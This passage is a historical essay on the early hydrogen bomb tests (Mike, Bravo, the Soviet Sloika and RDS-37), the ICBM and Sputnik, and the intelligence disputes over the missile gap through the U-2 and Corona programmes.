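The Mike test showed that the principle worked, but no aircraft could have carried the device. American planners expected it to take about 18 months after a successful test to add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile. That November the United States also fired King, a pure fission bomb with a yield of half a megaton. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Bethe had suggested such a bomb as a substitute for the hydrogen bomb, but King became a backup to it. If Mike had failed, the country would still have had a weapon about 25 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb.

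### The layer cake

On 8 August 1953 the Soviet premier, Georgi Malenkov, declared that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union first tested one four days later, in Kazakhstan. The device, which the physicist Andrei Sakharov had named Sloika after a layered pastry, used conventional explosives to compress alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel.

Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, put the Soviet bomb's yield at 400 kilotons, about 80% of it from fission. The bomb fitted into the same casing as the first Soviet atomic bomb, so an aircraft could carry it. In that respect it was ahead of Mike. But its designers could enlarge it only so far, because conventional explosives could not compress a much larger mass.

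American officials had reason to deny that the Soviet device was a true hydrogen bomb, since the answer affected who seemed to be winning. Carson Mark, who designed weapons at Los Alamos, didn't mind the term. "Want to call that a hydrogen bomb? Well, why not?" he told an interviewer, noting that the Soviets had obtained 400 kilotons with the help of fusion.

The test also shows that Bush's agreement could have worked well, because remote detection would have been good enough to reveal a violation. A panel that included Bethe and Fermi studied the debris within weeks and established that the bomb had used enriched uranium instead of plutonium, that a substantial fusion reaction had taken place, and that the design differed from Mike's. The panel could also estimate how much of the energy had come from fusion.

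An agreement not to test hydrogen bombs would have needed to define such a test. In 1951 the United States had tested a fission bomb that used a little fusion to improve its efficiency, and most of the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had supported that work. A ban on all fusion would have stopped it. Banning only large explosions would have required a size limit, and when American officials discussed a test moratorium in 1954, they worried that they had no clear criterion for setting one. They also lacked accurate ways to measure the size of Soviet explosions. The two governments could therefore have agreed that a test had taken place but disagreed about whether it was allowed.

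### Bravo

By the spring of 1954 the United States was ready to test hydrogen bombs that an aircraft could carry. The first, Bravo, replaced Mike's liquid deuterium with lithium deuteride, a solid that needs no refrigeration. Its designers expected a yield of 5 or 6 megatons, but it produced 15, the largest of any American test.

The designers had misjudged how the lithium in the fuel, which has two common isotopes, would react. They knew that lithium-6 turns partly into tritium when it absorbs a neutron, and that the tritium then fuses with deuterium, but they had treated lithium-7 as almost inert. A fast neutron can also produce tritium from lithium-7, and a fusion explosion releases enormous numbers of fast neutrons, so more of the fuel reacted than anyone had expected.

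Bravo therefore settled the feasibility question but also showed that the theory behind the bomb was incomplete. The designers had correctly predicted that it would work, but had left out a reaction that contributed much of its power. A successful test is good evidence that a device works, even if no one fully understands why, but much weaker evidence that the designers' calculations will hold for the next device.

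The mistake was also the kind that had worried Segrè before Trinity, since assuming the worst about known reactions does not protect against one the physicists have left out.

The fallout spread over inhabited islands in the Marshalls and over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The error in the expected yield contributed to the disaster because planners had based the danger zone partly on that figure, but the winds also contributed.

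Later in the same series, a device called Koon, from the new laboratory at Livermore, yielded 110 kilotons, about a tenth of the forecast. By then the United States had successfully fired several two-stage bombs. Koon's failure supports Bush's premise that a government could not safely rely on an untested hydrogen bomb, even after it had mastered the principle.

### From Sloika to a two-stage bomb

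Soviet designers first tried to raise Sloika's yield into the megaton range. By Wellerstein and Geist's account, some of the country's best specialists worked on this for about a year. By mid-1954 it was clear that a bomb small enough to deliver could not yield much more than half a megaton or a megaton without large amounts of expensive tritium. The designers nevertheless had a version with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons ready to test by August 1955.

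The Soviets did not fire the big Sloika, because Sakharov and his colleagues had found a better design, their own form of the two-stage bomb, which they called the Third Idea. The new bomb, RDS-37, needed about a quarter as much nuclear explosive as the Sloika. On 22 November 1955 an aircraft dropped an RDS-37 that the designers had limited to half its full power, and it yielded 1.6 megatons. The Soviets then dismantled the big Sloikas and reused the material.

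### What could Soviet scientists learn from Mike's debris?

The Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb three years after Mike. Hirsch and Mathews argue that the Americans may have revealed the principle themselves, through the debris Mike scattered around the world.

They argue that a chemist can infer from a two-stage bomb's fallout that its fusion fuel was very dense. The fission explosion in such a bomb squeezes the fuel far more than conventional explosives could. When the compressed fuel burns, it fills a small space with an enormous number of neutrons. Nearby uranium nuclei absorb many of them in quick succession and become heavy isotopes that do not occur in nature, which the chemist can find in the fallout. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. In a 1959 article on the debris, the physicist Alastair Cameron suggested that the deuterium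 had been strongly compressed.

Bethe, whom Hirsch and Mathews interviewed, thought Soviet scientists could have drawn the same conclusion, and he called compression the "key to the whole business". He thought Mike had probably led them to the right approach, though he could not prove it. He also said British scientists had told him in 1960 that they got the idea from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had collected and passed on to them.

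Bethe also suspected a leak because he thought the American discovery had resulted from several accidents. In a secret history of the programme from May 1952, he wrote that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets had followed a similar course. But an accident in one country is weak evidence about how hard an idea is to find. Compression was bound to interest anyone who had spent years failing to make fusion fuel burn, and the Soviets had already been compressing the fuel with explosives in Sloika.

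*On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*, a reply to Hirsch and Mathews by the Soviet participants Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996), denied that Soviet designers had learned the principle from Mike's fallout. Yulii Khariton had directed the building of the first Soviet thermonuclear devices, so he was in a position to know. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague did try to learn from the fallout by collecting boxes of fresh snow a few days after the test, but that a chemist accidentally poured the concentrated sample down the drain before anyone could analyse it.

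Both sides had a stake in the answer. Khariton and his colleagues had spent their careers on the Soviet bomb and had reason to want the credit for it. Bethe had long argued that Fuchs gave the Soviets nothing useful about the hydrogen bomb, and if they had learned the secret from the fallout, the blame lay with those who had insisted on an early test.

The timing counts against the debris theory more than for it. Bethe thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to study the fallout and then build a bomb. But the Americans had taken less than 20 months to get from Ulam and Teller's report to the Mike test, and they had to work out everything for themselves. If Soviet scientists had recognized the principle in Mike's debris that winter, they probably would not have spent so much of 1953 and 1954 trying to enlarge Sloika. They may have misread the evidence or taken a long time to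 interpret it. The American tests in the spring of 1954 also scattered debris, closer to the time when the Soviet designers changed course, so the designers could have learned from fallout even if they learned nothing from Mike's.

Wellerstein and Geist, who used Soviet documents released since the 1990s, argue instead that the experience of building Sloika was crucial to the discovery of the two-stage design. This would explain how the Soviets changed designs so soon after 1953 without help from American fallout.

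According to Goncharov's history, published by the American Institute of Physics (1996), Fuchs had given the Soviets a design in which radiation heated a light shell around the fuel. The design hinted at the later principle years before Mike, but Soviet scientists kept it as a backup and did not analyse it, because a different arrangement looked simpler. Fallout might have given them another hint that they overlooked.

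Soviet scientists could have learned from the size of the explosion as well as from its debris. York points out that the size showed them there was a much better way to build a hydrogen bomb than the one they tested in August 1953. Even without knowing what that way was, a designer struggling with Sloika's limits would have had more reason to look for another approach and less reason to think those limits were laws of nature. Nobody has measured how much this knowledge helped Sakharov's group, and the denials concern only the debris.

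### Was a chance missed?

In 1954 Bush testified that holding the test was a "grave error" and that those who had pushed it through had much to answer for. York and Bundy later argued in more detail, but for different policies.

York defended the 1949 advice that the United States hold back even if the Soviet Union did not. He compared what happened with two imagined histories in which the United States starts work on a hydrogen bomb only after the Soviet test of August 1953 alarms it. In the worse history, the Soviets still test their two-stage bomb in November 1955. York estimated that an American crash programme, with better computers than were available in 1950 and more experience of small fusion reactions, would have produced a two-stage bomb between two months before that test and five months after it, from September 1955 to April 1956. The American advantage in producing bombs would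 have mattered more than the difference in dates.

York thought that, without the example of Mike, the Soviets would most probably not have tested a two-stage bomb until 1957 or 1958. The later evidence about Sloika makes this less reassuring than it was when he wrote in 1975. Even without the two-stage idea, the Soviets might have tested a bomb of nearly two megatons in 1955, when the largest American bomb would have been King, at half a megaton. The Soviet bomb would have destroyed a little more than twice the area than King, by the two-thirds rule DuBridge used in 1949. This would hardly have upset the military balance, given the American advantage in numbers, but it might have caused a panic in Washington. The Soviets may also have wanted a megaton bomb so badly only because the Americans had one.

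Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought that no president could have survived politically if the Soviets had been first. He believed Truman was right to go ahead, given the choice his advisers presented, but that a chance was missed because nobody offered Truman the option of a mutual ban on tests. Bundy considered it "then or never", because such a ban could prevent hydrogen bombs only if it took effect before either side had one. He had been the panel's secretary and was hardly a neutral judge, but his claim was modest, since he did not argue that Stalin would have accepted the ban or that it would have lasted.

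The 1963 test ban treaty gives the mechanism some support. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and relied on their own means of detection to check compliance. The treaty left out underground tests, after Washington and London had pressed for international inspection for years, according to the National Security Archive. So a ban that relied on remote detection was workable where the evidence travelled through the air. But all three governments already had hydrogen bombs, so none had to give up a weapon it did not yet understand.

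Truman had asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb. The Soviet archives show that they could, but not how Moscow would have responded if the United States had proposed a test ban in autumn 1952. Stalin had approved the programme and showed no sign of wanting to stop it, but he died in March 1953, five months before the first Soviet device was ready. His successors would therefore have decided whether to break a ban.

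## 1945–1957: the long-range missile and Sputnik

In December 1945 Vannevar Bush told a Senate committee that an accurate intercontinental rocket could not be built for many years. He was judging by the German V-2, which had carried a warhead of nearly a tonne about 300 kilometres. Gainor (2011), in *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, finds that the V-2's cost, its poor accuracy and its failure to decide the war limited military interest in rockets.

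Scientists advising the Army Air Forces were more hopeful. Theodore von Kármán, the aerodynamicist who led them, toured Germany in the spring of 1945 and reported in August that "a transoceanic rocket can be produced". In the group's final report, which appeared in the same month as Bush's testimony, the physicist Hugh Dryden predicted that another war would probably open with large numbers of missiles fired from 1,000 to 6,000 miles away. Von Kármán's claim that a rocket could cross an ocean did not quite contradict Bush, who doubted that it would hit its target.

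### Power, guidance and heat

A ballistic missile has to gain nearly all its speed in a few minutes. If the exhaust leaves the engine at speed *u*, and the rocket weighs *m*₀ with full tanks and *m*₁ with empty ones, then, ignoring gravity and air resistance, it gains a speed of

*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁).

A rocket with an exhaust speed of 2.5 kilometres a second must weigh about twice as much full as empty to fly 300 kilometres. To fly 8,000 kilometres, roughly the distance between the United States and Russia, it must reach about 6.8 kilometres a second and weigh fifteen times as much full as empty. The tanks and engines take up most of the empty weight, leaving very little for a warhead. Designers can make the rocket drop some of its tanks and engines during the flight, but this adds ways for it to fail.

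Guidance was harder still. Any error in speed or direction when the engines stop causes a larger miss the farther the missile flies. On an 8,000-kilometre flight, an error of one metre a second in speed moves the point of impact by about four kilometres, and an error of one degree in direction moves it by more than a hundred.

The warhead then has to survive its return through the atmosphere. At 6.8 kilometres a second, each kilogram of it carries about three times the energy needed to boil away a kilogram of iron. A warhead of the right shape leaves most of the resulting heat in the air, but in 1945 engineers had no experience of such speeds.

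Air force leaders thought winged, jet-powered missiles were a better prospect for long distances than ballistic ones, and by Gainor's account they began to change their minds only around 1951. They had paid for one programme to test a ballistic rocket, but it ended in 1949 after three launches.

### Why a lighter bomb made the missile worth building

An inaccurate missile is useful only if its warhead destroys a wide area. Engineers describe accuracy by the radius *C* of the circle in which half the missiles land. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions, the chance of landing within a distance *R* of the target is 1 − 2^(−*R*²/*C*²).

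Suppose a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki destroys a certain target from 1.5 kilometres away. That distance grows as the cube root of the yield, so a one-megaton bomb destroys the same target from about 5.4 kilometres. With guidance that lands half the missiles within 5 kilometres of the target, the Nagasaki-type warhead has a 6% chance of destroying it, while the one-megaton warhead has a better than even chance.

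A warhead's weight mattered as much as its yield, because each extra kilogram required many more kilograms of rocket and fuel. Mike, the hydrogen device tested in 1952, was far too heavy for a missile to carry, so its success did not help missile development until designers could see how to make a much smaller device.

The National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* (1960) records how Herbert York, by then at the Defense Department, explained to Eisenhower why long-range missiles had gained priority. They had once ranked lowest because their warheads were too weak and their guidance too poor. In 1953 the Secretary of Defense ordered a review, and a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann recommended developing a long-range missile. By then, York said, experts better understood that a warhead of limited weight could have a high yield. George Kistiakowsky,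 who had worked with the committee, recalled that in 1953 every plan for the Atlas missile still called for a Nagasaki-type bomb.

The Air Force gave the Atlas missile high priority in March 1954, the month of the Bravo test. Von Neumann's committee had made its recommendation before that test, so it relied on what bomb designers expected to achieve. A second committee under von Neumann then turned Atlas into a development programme. As the expected warhead shrank, so did the missile, from seven engines to five and then three.

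Some historians have blamed the late start on the Air Force's attachment to piloted aircraft. Gainor argues that weak bombs and difficult engineering mattered more, and the timing of the 1954 decision supports him. But weak bombs cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union had no better ones and worked steadily on ballistic missiles from 1945. Another reason, from York's account, is that American bombers could reach Soviet targets from nearby bases, while the Soviet Union had no bases close to the United States.

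Soviet designers chose their missile design earlier than the Americans did. Herbert Scoville, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, told the same meeting that the Soviets had probably planned the missile around a bulky warhead like the device they tested in 1953. By the time they tested a lighter bomb in 1955, it was too late to change the design, so the rocket was about twice the size of Atlas.

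### The R-7 in 1957

Sergei Korolev was the chief designer of the rocket, the R-7. The day after its first launch, he and three officials described the flight in a top-secret telegram, *Report to the CPSU Central Committee* (Riabikov, Nedelin and colleagues, 1957). They wrote that the flight had stayed close to plan for 70 seconds and that an automatic system had shut down the engines at 103 seconds. Searchers had found two of the rocket's five parts, and engineers still had to examine about 20 kilometres of film recordings before they could say what went wrong.

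The later launches appear below as The Space Review's *Sputnik remembered* describes them.

| Date in 1957 | What happened | What Soviet officials disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Engines shut down after 103 seconds | Nothing |
| 9–11 June | Three attempts; the rocket never left the pad | Nothing |
| 12 July | Rocket destroyed after 33 seconds | Nothing |
| 21 August | Flew 6,500 km; warhead broke up | A complete success |
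| 7 September | Crossed the Soviet Union; warhead broke up | Khrushchev mentioned a success to a French politician |
| 4 October | Put Sputnik in orbit | A success |

Three of the six rockets had failed, and neither of the warhead containers that came down over the target area had survived. An outsider relying only on public announcements would have known of just two attempts, both successful.

The warhead container broke up about ten kilometres above the target on the August flight, but the flight was still a major advance because the engines, boosters and guidance had all worked over the full test range. The Soviet news agency TASS did not mention the breakup in its *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957), released five days after the flight. It claimed that the tests "completely bore out the correctness of calculations and the chosen design" and that rockets could now reach any region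 of the globe.

Many people in the West were unimpressed by the Soviet announcement. A New Zealand newspaper, The Press, reported the missile only as a Russian claim in *Russia Claims New Weapon* (1957). According to RussianSpaceWeb, the announcement went largely unnoticed. When a congressional subcommittee asked the CIA about it, the deputy director replied that the agency could neither confirm nor deny the claim from the available intelligence.

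Debris revealed the Soviet bomb test of 1949, but a missile that flies from Kazakhstan to Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, leaves nothing comparable for a foreign aircraft to collect. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David 2020) finds that the United States had no system that could detect or track launches from Tyuratam, the range in Kazakhstan, and learned of both flights from Soviet statements. The United States did have intercepted messages about activity there, and on 28 August a U-2 spy plane took clear photographs of the site, which showed one finished launch area.

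These clues made the Soviet claim plausible without proving it. The CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (18 September 1957) concluded that two missiles had "probably" flown. It reached this conclusion partly because earlier Soviet statements of this kind had generally been true. The analysts had no evidence of the missiles' range or accuracy apart from those statements and the length of the test range.

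### How a failed warhead helped to launch a satellite

Korolev had wanted to launch a satellite all year, but he needed the approval of a state commission. When he proposed it after the August flight, several members objected that their factories were too busy. He then suggested letting the Politburo, the country's top political body, decide whether the Soviet Union should be first. Nobody on the commission wanted to be responsible for sending the question to the Politburo, so they agreed on condition that the R-7 succeed once more.

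The second break-up of the warhead strengthened Korolev's case for launching a satellite. Engineers would need weeks or months to find the cause and might have to design a new container. Meanwhile, they could learn more about the rocket by flying it with a different load. A satellite did not have to come back, so the military let him have an R-7.

Korolev also feared that the Americans would launch first. In late September scientists from six countries met in Washington, and the title of one American paper suggested to him that a satellite would be in orbit by the time its author spoke. The KGB found no sign of an American launch, and the Americans were not preparing one, but Korolev still moved his own from 7 October to 4 October to get ahead of them.

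During the launch, one booster was slow to reach full thrust, a fuel regulator failed after 16 seconds, and the main engine stopped a second early. The satellite still separated as planned. Korolev refused to celebrate until his radio operators heard it again after a full orbit.

### What the satellite proved

People outside the Soviet Union could verify Sputnik without trusting the Soviet government, because civilian radio stations in other countries picked up its signal and scientists could work out its orbit for themselves. The satellite therefore showed that the Soviet Union had a rocket able to reach orbit, which requires a speed of nearly eight kilometres a second, more than a missile needs to travel between continents. A month later the Soviet Union launched a second, much heavier satellite. From its reported weight, American analysts calculated that the same rocket could carry a 2,000-pound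 warhead 5,500 nautical miles.

Sputnik did not demonstrate a working missile, because its flight avoided the stage at which the R-7 had twice failed. Nobody outside the Soviet programme could have known that from watching it.

The Sputnik launch also did not show that the rocket was accurate, because a satellite can miss its planned orbit by a wide margin and still succeed. By The Space Review's figures, the highest point of Sputnik's orbit was 50 to 90 kilometres lower than planned. A speed roughly 13 to 23 metres a second too low would account for this. The same shortfall would land a warhead 50 to 100 kilometres short of a target 8,000 kilometres away.

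The Americans could have made a similar demonstration earlier. On 20 September 1956 the Army fired a four-stage rocket that climbed 682 miles and reached 13,000 miles an hour. According to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik*, its last stage might have reached orbit, but the Navy had the satellite project, so the Army filled the nose with sand. Eisenhower had chosen the Navy's new Vanguard rocket for its scientific value and to keep the project separate from military missiles. Both choices delayed the American satellite.

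Secrecy made the United States look further behind the Soviet Union than it was. At a meeting of the National Security Council (1957) on 10 October, Eisenhower's adviser Robert Cutler suggested that the government might have announced an American missile flight of 3,500 miles, which it had kept quiet. Yet the government let television cameras film the Vanguard launch on 6 December, when the rocket rose four feet, fell back and exploded. The day before, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had urged the Council not to announce any more launches until the satellite was in orbit, which was already the Soviet practice.

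Atlas also first flew in 1957 and entered service in 1959. York later told Eisenhower that the missile became available for space work two years after the comparable Soviet rocket. The Soviet lead in large rockets was therefore real, and it resulted partly from the American choice to wait for a smaller warhead. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates still thought that choice had been the right military decision.

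### The forecasts before the launch

American intelligence had expected a Soviet satellite for almost two years before Sputnik. In December 1955 the US intelligence agencies agreed in a National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could launch one by 1958. In their next estimate, in March 1957, they concluded that it could do so that year and would probably make a major effort to be first. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed Eisenhower and the National Security Council several times.

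Nobody gave the president a date for the Sputnik launch. In the spring of 1957 analysts saw signs of preparation at Tyuratam, but the same rocket could carry a warhead or a satellite, and they could not tell which it would be. On 5 July Dulles wrote that there was not enough evidence to give a probability for any date. Twelve days later a CIA report quoted a Soviet scientist as saying, "we will launch it this September or October".

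Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, later recalled that her unit had known Sputnik's likely launch dates by May, although the earliest surviving report that gives them is from July. She urged Colonel Jack White, who chaired the relevant committee, to warn policymakers. He refused because the information came from the Soviets and he didn't believe what they said in public. She bet him a case of champagne that the satellite would go up, and won.

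David's study emphasizes that American officials learned of the launch from a Soviet announcement, and the National Security Archive's introduction to the study counts Sputnik among the breakthroughs that intelligence missed. Analysts had still correctly forecast what the Soviet Union could do, but they had no means of observing the launch. In a 1958 review, the CIA acknowledged that it had said the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957 but had not predicted that they would.

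Eisenhower could have used the forecasts to speed up the American satellite. CIA officials had warned since 1954 that the first country in orbit would gain prestige, and in 1955 Eisenhower's adviser Nelson Rockefeller called the effort to launch a satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower did not see it as a race, and more precise intelligence would probably not have changed his mind.

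Even so, on 10 October Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, said the launch had shown that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than officials had believed, although they had always thought the Soviets capable of orbiting a satellite. The public was much more surprised, and the size of its reaction surprised the administration.

### When everyone knows that everyone knows

Before October 1957, a few hundred officials may have believed that the Soviet Union could soon reach orbit. A senator who did not attend the briefings had no reason to share that belief, and a foreign minister who suspected it could not assume that his colleagues did. Sputnik made the Soviet capability common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew of it, knew that everyone else did too, and could act on that.

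Public knowledge differs from knowledge that many people hold privately. Suppose every member of an alliance suspects that its protector has fallen behind, but each thinks it is alone in its doubts. None will raise the subject, for fear of looking disloyal. Once they all hear Sputnik's beeping on the radio, each knows that the others are wondering too, and the question comes up at the next meeting, even though their private estimates may hardly have changed.

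Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, told the National Security Council on 10 October 1957 that even the best allies needed to be assured that the Soviet Union had not overtaken the United States. He also expected more trouble defending the American position on disarmament at the United Nations. Khrushchev could now cite Sputnik, a success that no American official could deny. His government's claim six weeks earlier to have an intercontinental missile had been easy to dismiss.

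U-2 photographs suggested to Eisenhower that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles. This was one reason he stayed calm, telling reporters on 9 October that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". In November Allen Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower declined, partly because the flights violated Soviet airspace. Americans had seen public proof of Soviet strength, but they still had only the president's word that the danger was limited.

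### From one rocket to hundreds

After Sputnik, experts told journalists that a country able to orbit a satellite could fire a warhead at Washington, and that without this ability a country could not hit back. Many Americans drew the same conclusions. According to American Heritage, a Gallup poll soon found that half the public thought the Soviets led in long-range rockets. By early 1958 more than a third believed that Soviet missiles could destroy most American cities within hours.

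Fear of a single Soviet missile went only slightly beyond the evidence, because the Soviets could expect to solve the warhead problem eventually. Destroying most American cities would take a large force, with factories, launch sites and trained crews, and Sputnik was not evidence that the Soviets had any of these.

Even so, it was reasonable to worry somewhat more after Sputnik. Suppose that in September 1957 someone gave a 50% chance that the Soviet Union had no rocket of this power, a 35% chance that it had one but would deploy only a few for several years, and a 15% chance that it had one and would soon deploy hundreds. Sputnik rules out the first possibility and raises the other two to 70% and 30%. The chance of a large force has doubled, but a small force is still more than twice as likely. The ratio between them is the same as before, since a single launch would look the same in either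 case.

If anything, the R-7's size was a reason to expect fewer of these missiles. It weighed about 273 tons at launch and burned its fuel with liquid oxygen, which boils away and so cannot stay in the tanks. The CIA's *Soviet Technical Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1961) counted these features as inherent disadvantages in a weapon and noted that the launch sites would have to be near railways. By then the Soviet Union had made about 35 generally successful launches of the missile on its test range, but U.S. intelligence agencies still had little direct evidence of how many it had deployed and even less of how many it was producing.

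## 1957–1961: the missile gap and why photographs could close it

By 1958 nobody in Washington seriously doubted that an intercontinental missile could work. Officials argued about how many the Soviet Union had and whether it would soon have far more than the United States. Bird and Bird call this "missile gap" a misperception in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of histories and documents that the CIA published in 2013. They blame it on Soviet secrecy and boasting, thin intelligence, biased analysis, and the real success of the Soviet missile tests.

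The Soviet leaders knew how many missiles they had ready to fire. In mid-1961 they had four launchers.

The number of Soviet launchers mattered because most American nuclear weapons were on bombers at known bases. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a National Intelligence Estimate from June 1961, estimates the possible effects of a single surprise volley. With about 50 launchers, Soviet planners could be confident of exploding a warhead over each of the 25 principal American metropolitan areas. With about 100, they would have a fair chance of severely damaging the bomber bases, and the United States might then be unable to strike back in strength.

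### How analysts arrived at a number

The first large forecast of Soviet missiles grew out of an earlier scare about bombers. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a history that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the scare to a Moscow air show in July 1955, where American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They used that figure and the factory's floor space to calculate that the Soviet Union could have about 500 by the early 1960s.

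CIA economists then looked at photographs of the planes' tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making bombers in batches of five, while the forecast had assumed batches of ten.

After Sputnik, the agencies replaced their high bomber forecast with a missile forecast. In late 1957 they wrote that the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan finds no solid evidence behind the figure. The analysts had stopped expecting a large bomber force but still believed that the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy American bases and cities, and they thought this would take about 500 missiles.

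Analysts had no equivalent of aircraft tail numbers for missiles, so they calculated what a factory could produce. In the June 1961 estimate, they assumed that one large plant could reach 10 to 15 missiles a month after 18 months. A plant that started in early 1959 and sped up steadily would have made roughly 90 to 135 missiles by mid-1960 and another 120 to 180 in the following year. This agrees with the estimate's total of 200 to 300 by mid-1961. After allowing for tests and space launches, the analysts estimated that 125 to 200 would be available to the armed forces.

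The analysts had narrowed the search for the plant to a few large factories, probably in the city of Kuybyshev, but had not identified it and could not rule out a second one. Their calculation therefore showed how many missiles the Soviet Union could have made if it had wanted to. They acknowledged that the true figure could be higher or lower, and that launch sites took longer to prepare than missiles did.

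Test flights were better evidence, because by 1958 the United States could follow them with a radar in Turkey and other instruments. By August of that year, it had counted only six long-range Soviet tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told CIA director Allen Dulles that there must have been more, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use. An Air Force colonel led a search for more tests but found none, and suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range missiles.

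If the count of test flights was right, the forecast of 500 missiles was probably wrong. The CIA took several months to accept this, because analysts did not know how long to wait for more tests before concluding that the Soviets were not in a hurry. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more flights by the following July. When the panel met again in late August 1959, there had been only 15, and it decided that the programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace.

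But the tests also misled the analysts. Because the Soviets kept flying the R-7, the panel did not doubt that they would deploy it, and still thought they might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. The Soviet leaders had in fact decided to deploy very few of these unwieldy rockets and wait for a smaller one.

Khrushchev encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of intercontinental missiles, and CIA analysts believed him. In the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's public discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali draws on Soviet records to explain why Khrushchev bluffed. In late 1959 Khrushchev chose to spend more on consumer goods and cut conventional forces while better missiles were being developed. He knew this would leave the Soviet Union behind for some years, and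 he feared that the Americans would take advantage if they found out.

Khrushchev may even have been able to check whether his bluff was working. The historian John Prados says that Soviet intelligence had recruited William Whalen, an American colonel who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could read the National Intelligence Estimates. So while the Americans were trying to learn the size of the Soviet force, the Soviets were trying to learn how large the Americans believed it was.

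### Forecasts for one date

The table shows how many Soviet launchers each agency expected in mid-1961, except for the September majority figure, which is for the date of the estimate. From 1959, analysts focused more on launchers than on missiles, because a missile in a warehouse could not be used in a surprise attack.

| Date of estimate | CIA and majority | Air Force | Army and Navy | State Department |
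|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the majority range | High end of the majority range |
| August 1960 | Between 50 and 200 | About 200 | About 50 | Between the CIA and the Air Force |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 | 10–25 |
| **Actual, mid-1961** | **4** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

The forecasts matched each service's interests. A large Soviet force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and gave the lowest figures. The CIA had less at stake in the defence budget, but Prados points out that it was trying to establish itself as an authority on military questions, which had been the armed services' territory.

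Many officials dismissed the Army's and Navy's figures because of this rivalry. The Navy also had less credibility because its intelligence chief, Kaplan reports, had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. But the two services gave good reasons for their low figure in June 1961, even though they also had a motive for wanting one. They argued that launchers for so large a missile would be a major construction project, and that American intelligence would have noticed any substantial number of them. An intensive search had not identified even one probable site.

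The State Department's intelligence chief objected that the June estimate gave only a probable range, 50 to 100 launchers. He thought a president also needed to know the largest force the evidence did not rule out, which he put at 200. His criticism was fair, because the range made the agencies look much better informed than they were.

People outside the agencies often saw only the highest figures. At RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, strategists tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 missiles and believed they were being cautious. Kaplan says they did not know some agencies expected only 50.

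In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the intelligence agencies were now judging what the Soviets intended to do and not just what they could do. Senators suspected that the government had changed its method to get a comforting answer, and they questioned Dulles for most of a day. Part of the evidence for the lower estimates of Soviet missiles came from U-2 flights, which were so secret that nobody in Congress knew of them, according to Kaplan. The flights gave Eisenhower good reason to be calm, but he could not cite them in public.

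### What the U-2 could not rule out

A U-2 spy plane could take excellent pictures of any launch site it flew over. But each flight violated Soviet airspace and risked a protest or worse, and at the height of the missile gap dispute Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months.

The planes photographed about 7.5% of Soviet territory between January 1959 and June 1960, according to a July 1960 survey released by the CIA (1995). They covered 13.6% of the land suitable for missile sites and 11.5% of the railway routes, which mattered more because the R-7 travelled by rail. They had photographed parts of only three of the eight regions the agencies had marked for urgent search. Travellers looking out of train windows had made reliable observations along perhaps another 7% of the railways.

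The CIA's analysts thought they should still have seen some sign of a large Soviet missile programme if one existed. Judging from American experience, they estimated that a programme of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers and many factories. They found no activity on that scale. The Air Force replied that the evidence lay in places nobody had photographed, and the coverage was too thin to disprove this.

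On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers took off in a U-2 to photograph, among other places, suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya in northern Russia. The Soviets shot him down before he reached those sites, and the United States stopped flying U-2s over the Soviet Union. The next US intelligence estimate, in August, had 36 dissenting footnotes.

### Corona

The United States had been developing Corona, a satellite to replace the U-2, since early 1958. Corona photographed the ground on film and dropped the film to Earth in a capsule, which an aircraft was supposed to catch by its parachute. The early launches failed one after another. Richard Bissell, who ran the programme for the CIA, recalled that engineers never got the hardware back, so they had to infer the fault from radio signals, make a repair and find out from the next launch whether they had guessed right.

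On 19 August 1960 an Air Force crew caught the first capsule of film near Hawaii, 110 days after Powers was shot down. The satellite had made seven passes over the Soviet Union and its allies and photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Analysts found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites in the pictures.

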